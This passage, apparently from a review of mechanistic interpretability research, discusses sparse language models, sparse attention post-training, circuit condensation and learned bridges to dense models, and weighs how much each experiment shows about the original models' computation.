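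Yan and colleagues also looked for circuits in both sparse models. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits from the model trained from scratch either left the score intact or raised it. Gao and colleagues' finding that circuits are necessary for a task may therefore not extend to less sparse models or other tasks.

Attention can become much sparser than this, at least in the connections between tokens. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training two models with a penalty on these connections, while keeping the loss close to its original value.

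| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Attention connections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The final loss was within 0.01 of the target in both models. Task circuits had 5 to 97 times fewer attention connections than before. In attribution graphs for GPT-2, the connections between features passed through about 16 times fewer pairs of token positions.

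These percentages are small partly because standard attention gives every earlier token some weight, so the original model counts as 100% connected. The weight matrices also stay dense, so a token that reads from just one other token may still combine hundreds of features from it. The experiment therefore shows that most connections between tokens are unnecessary, but not how many features interact in the connections that remain.

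*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) shows most clearly why a sparse version of a model is poor evidence about the original. The method concentrates a single behaviour in fewer connections between attention heads and MLPs. It repeatedly cuts the weakest connections, then trains a small add-on to the weights to restore the original outputs. It keeps a cut only if task accuracy and general language ability stay within 5% of their original levels.

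In 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, the final circuits were smaller than those from the best method without retraining, by a factor of 8.1 on average. Running the same search without changing the weights gave larger circuits than the final ones in 29 cases. Most of the reduction therefore came from moving the computation into fewer connections. The original models probably spread it across more connections, though these behaviours may not require them.

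### Bridges to an existing dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models directly to ordinary ones by training a sparse model to follow a particular dense model step by step. They linked the two models with bridges, which are small learned maps between the models' activations, placed before every attention and MLP sublayer. Each bridge has an encoder that turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that turns them back. A bridge is in effect an SAE whose latents are the sparse model's residual channels.

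The dense model stays fixed while the bridges and the sparse model are trained together. Besides the usual prediction loss, training penalises translation errors. It also uses hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and whose final predictions have to match the original dense model's. Gao and colleagues trained only on runs with a single crossing, though ideally training would cover every mixture of sparse and dense sublayers, which means 256 combinations for a four-layer model with eight sublayers.

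Bridges avoid the main problem with the 16-fold comparison because they learn a basis for the dense model instead of assuming that its own channels are the right basis. Suppose one could replace any sublayer of the dense model with its sparse counterpart, with a bridge on each side, and the predictions hardly changed. This would show that a dictionary exists in which a few connections per feature are enough to reproduce what the sublayer does. The same dictionary would also have to suit both the output of one sublayer and the input of the next.

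The evidence so far consists of two small tests on a four-layer dense model. In the first, the researchers found a channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark. They changed the channel's value from double to single and used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that marks lines ending in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker than in the first test.

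These tests suggest that the two models represent some of the same information, but they don't show that the dense model computes it from the same few inputs. The sparse model could compute it differently, as a transcoder can. Gao and colleagues also found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, about as consistently as two dense models trained from different random seeds, but models with different mechanisms could also agree in this way.

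A stronger test would measure how much the loss rises when sparse sublayers replace dense ones, including in mixtures of the two that training did not cover. The neuron-shuffling control and the tests of single connections proposed for dictionaries would also be useful here. Drori's models also had bridges, but none of the reported results used them, so we still don't know how much of a dense model's behaviour would be preserved if sparse sublayers replaced its own.
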